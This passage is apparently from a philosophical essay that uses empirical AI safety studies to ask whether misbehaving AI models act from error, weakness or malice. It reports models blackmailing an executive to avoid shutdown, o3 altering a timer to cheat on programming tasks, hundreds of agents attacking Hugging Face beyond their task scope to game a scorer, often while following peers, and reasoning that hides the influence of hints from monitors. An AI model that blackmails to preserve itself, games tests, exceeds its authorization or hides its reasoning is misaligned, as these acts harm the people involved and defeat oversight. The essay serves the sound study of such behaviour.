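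| Idle text | What it wrote played no part in the act. | Nothing that changes only the text |

"Judged" and "wanted" here describe how a system works, and leave open whether it has a will.

### Hints that models don't mention

The standard test of faithfulness uses planted hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was added, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would include that influence. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned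 doing so less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones. The rate varied just as much with the kind of hint.

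| What the hint said | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Labels attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

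(The sixth hint moved the target answer to the top of the list, and rarely changed what a model chose.)

The higher faithfulness scores of newer models can't be fairly compared with earlier scores. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, nearly twice the earlier figure for the same model, and attributed the difference partly to his more explicit hints. The measurement is also uncertain, since a second method of classifying the same answers put the overall rate at 82.6%.

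Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved deferring to someone. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. So a chain of thought may be most complete where a monitor most needs it to be, although Chen and colleagues' result for rewarded cheating is evidence against this.

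A model that omits a hint has usually made a mistake of fact, such as giving the wrong answer to a chemistry question. The stolen answer key is the only hint that raises the possibility of malice. A model that writes that the answer came from unauthorised access, and then uses it, resembles the ambitious man with the rumour. But Young's hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, so the model may just have been following it.

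*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of these omissions are merely incomplete explanations. The paper tested this by generating many chains of thought for each question and checking whether at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and a hint about a professor's opinion, the share of questions with at least one mention approached 90% for one small Google model but stayed below 50% for two others. This shows that a model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

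*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem with ordinary questions that contained no planted hints. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two opposite questions and wrote different reasoning to support it each time. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less.

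### Unfaithful reasoning that still does something

A hint can influence a model's answer through its chain of thought even when the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a DeepSeek model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times.

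When the model was given reasoning written with the hint present, but not the hint itself, it reached the hinted answer more often the more of that reasoning it received. The effect usually built up gradually. No single sentence was obviously biased, but the hint had influenced which facts came up and whether the model reconsidered its reasoning. The word "Wait", which often marks second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

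This is very similar to Caulfield's account of wrongdoing, in which the will keeps reason's attention on the attractive side of an act. The ambitious man could spend a week thinking about the salary without writing anything false about it. His reasoning would produce his decision but leave out why he kept thinking about the salary.

Macar and colleagues also studied how another model decides whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumés differed only in the names, which suggested different sexes and ethnic groups. Models' stated reasons almost never include a candidate's sex or ethnicity. But the names affected how often the model made other points, such as that a candidate was overqualified, and those points affected its decision. "Overqualified" works like one of Raz's masking beliefs, which hide a person's real motive from him, although there may be nobody for the model's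 motive to be hidden from.

### Models that call blackmail wrong

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat.

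Read literally, these chains of thought describe malice. The models identified the act as wrong, weighed that wrong against being shut down or failing at their task, and decided to go ahead. This wasn't weakness of will, because they didn't conclude that they should refrain. An intellectualist would say they made the error Aquinas attributes to malicious people, thinking that what they stood to gain was worth the wrong.

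The models might also have made a factual mistake, taking the scenario for a game in which nobody could get hurt. Lynch and colleagues checked this by sorting Claude Opus 4's runs by what it wrote about the scenario. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If it did harm only because it thought the harm was imaginary, we would expect the opposite. But this evidence again relies on stated beliefs, which may not be the ones that caused the model's actions.

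To find out whether the text affected what the models did, Macar and colleagues took from each of four models 20 chains of thought that had led to blackmail. They removed each sentence in turn and had the model continue 100 times from that point. Models often restate a deleted idea a few lines later, so the researchers also repeated the procedure until the idea no longer reappeared.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival came before ethics, were the easiest to remove, and removing them made almost no difference. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. It was about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation sentences. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and equally likely, this would be a change of two to four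 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences in which the model planned what to write to the executive had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that statements about self-preservation are rationalisations, and that this casts doubt on whether self-preservation drives the blackmail. The first suggestion may be right, but the second doesn't follow. When such a statement is deleted, the threat to the model is still in the emails, and the model could still be responding to it. The experiment shows that the statement has little effect on the blackmail, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

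Changing the situation is a better test of what the sentence reports. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten newer models in 35 scenarios and found almost no misconduct when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. Threats to a model's continued existence or its goals produced more misconduct than other threats did. So being under threat does seem to affect how models act, even if writing about the threat doesn't. These results don't show whether a model sees its continued existence as good in any sense beyond acting to secure it.

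The newer models also differ greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of runs on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. *AM-Bench* reports that models can misbehave without showing full awareness of what they are doing in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed full awareness in 99.8% of runs. This seems to be only limited evidence for Socrates' view that people who understand what they are doing don't do wrong, because it comes from one model, whose developers may have trained it both to think through such situations and to behave well in them. The 2025 models that called blackmail unethical are evidence against his view.

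*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a similar one about corporate espionage, and none of its 48 runs ended in the harmful act. But there were only three runs for each of the 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, and a model that misbehaves half the time would still produce three harmless runs one time in eight. The scenarios had also been public for a year, and the paper calls for harder and less familiar ones.

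All these rates count acts. Under the instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for instance, a response that considers blackmail but doesn't go through with it doesn't count as blackmail. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but two models with the same score can have very different reasons for what they did.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that language models don't reason morally at all, so it is a category mistake to ask about a model's motives or look for malice in it. Human writing is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and other forced bargains, and they say a model that has learned from it will produce blackmail when one side has all the leverage.

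Sornette and colleagues may be right about where models learned to blackmail people. But people also learn blackmail from others, and knowing where a particular blackmailer learned it doesn't tell us whether they are acting from malice. The theory also has trouble explaining why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 behave so differently, since both presumably learned from much the same human writing. Sornette and colleagues could answer that training suppresses such behaviour without removing what the model has learned, and that the suppression may fail under pressure.

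### Cheating that a model disowns

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on programming tasks. For example, it altered the timer meant to measure how fast its program ran. In one set of tasks, METR caught it cheating in 39 of 128 attempts. METR asked the model ten times whether the user had intended a solution of this kind, and it answered no each time.

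o3 could recognise cheating when METR asked about it separately, but it may not have been doing so while it cheated. Aristotle would say that someone can have knowledge without using it, so the cheating could have been a lapse of attention rather than malice. Or training may have rewarded cheating directly, so that what o3 says about cheating is largely unrelated to whether it cheats.

A much more serious incident in July 2026 makes the first explanation less likely for newer systems. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they wrote during the attack, when many recognised that it was outside their task. One agent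 wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's computers.

METR used AI systems to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
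| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents' most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it, and they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. None of the motives in the table is a wish to do harm. If these stated motives caused the agents' actions, the agents fit the axiom at least in the thin sense, because they were pursuing something other than wrongdoing.

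Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got their answers. If they had known it wouldn't, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. By Aquinas's test, the attack was therefore a wrong done through ignorance. But their mistake was about how to get away with cheating, not about the good, and it doesn't explain why they were willing to cheat.

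Malice describes the agents' written reasoning fairly well. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It concluded that it should carry on, so this isn't weakness. The case is more like Augustine's theft, since the agent gives its peers' behaviour as a reason, though nothing it wrote suggests that it was ashamed to hold back. Its appeal to its peers is some evidence that copies of a program can influence one another.

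Moral objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, doubted whether this was appropriate, and asked the other agents to approve or veto it. One of them vetoed it as manipulation, and the first agent treated the veto as final. These cases suggest that the agents' ethical remarks sometimes affected their actions, although METR did not test this by removing the remarks. More often, the agents stated an objection and carried on. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

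### Avowals of malice after narrow training

Some AI models give answers that openly express a wish to do harm. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them to the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

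If a person talked like this, we would count it as evidence that he wanted to do evil. But the researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, with the requests changed so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. That model didn't become malicious. Since the code was identical, the first model had apparently learned what sort of assistant would slip flawed code to someone who trusted it.

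Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They separated a model's internal activity into many features and found one that was active for morally dubious characters in its training text. Strengthening this feature in an ordinary model made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in a model that had become malicious made such answers rarer. Retraining the malicious model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely removed the behaviour.

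Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways.

Error doesn't explain these results well, unless we say that the model has a false idea of what it is supposed to be like. Weakness doesn't either, because the model expresses no better judgement that it fails to follow. The obvious remaining explanations are malice and text that has no effect on what the model does, but the internal feature shows that the choice between them is too simple. The model's villainous remarks may be like an actor's lines, as Aristotle said of the words of weak-willed people. But if the same feature also makes the model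 write harmful code or sabotage an experiment, the role has real effects.

Even so, we can't conclude that the model wants evil for its own sake. The feature explains why it talks and acts like a villain, but not why villainy appeals to a villain. Milton's Satan, for example, wanted liberty, but a model that imitates characters like him could repeat his lines whether or not it has anything like that reason.

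### Telling the explanations apart by experiment

Idle text is the easiest of the four explanations to test, because researchers can change what a model has written and see whether it acts differently. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted sentences one at a time from the reasoning of 16 recent models on two kinds of task, classifying text as positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning decorative. The answers of some models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, depended more on the written reasoning.

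Calling the written reasoning "decorative" may be too strong. If two sentences each give enough reason for an answer, deleting one won't change the answer, but deleting both would. A model may also not need written reasoning to classify a review as positive, just as a person can write out a sum whose answer he already knows. A decision about whether to blackmail someone could depend much more on the written reasoning.

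The effect of a change also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from elsewhere had little effect. They also sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept one with the right meaning. Sentences produced this way had a much larger effect and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. So if an inserted objection has no effect, that doesn't show that the model's own objections have none. The model may treat the inserted sentence as out of place, as a person might if a stranger interrupted his train of thought.

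Researchers could in principle separate error from malice. They could correct a suspected mistake, for example by truthfully telling the agents that the scoring program wouldn't check their methods. If the agents still attacked, that mistake wasn't the cause. Researchers could also give a model what it seems to want without its having to do wrong, as when the manager offers the ambitious man the job before he lies. In the blackmail scenario, the executive could cancel the shutdown before the model acts. But if an agent's only error is thinking that the gain is worth the wrong, correcting that error may be the same as making the agent care less about the gain. Aquinas's account of malice already faced this difficulty, which better instruments don't remove.

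Weakness and malice are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the agent recognises that the act is wrong and does it anyway. A malicious agent has also judged that it should go ahead, but we can't infer that judgement from the act. One test would be to offer the agent a way to restrain itself beforehand, as a man who knows he drinks too much may ask a friend to hide the bottle. A weak-willed agent might accept a rule that blocks the harmful act, while a malicious one would refuse it or try to get around it. The agent that asked its peers for a veto before sending an email sought a similar restraint.

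Changing a model's internal features might test whether it wants evil as evil, which questionnaires and confessions can't do. If researchers could weaken the feature by which a model represents an act as wrong, without affecting anything else, a model like the ambitious man should become more willing to act or stay the same, because the wrongness was at most holding it back, while one like the perverse man should lose interest. Researchers would have to be sure that they hadn't also weakened the model's sense that the act was harmful or dramatic. Even if the model did lose interest, it might have been using the wrongness as a means to something else, like the man who does wrong to prove that he is free.
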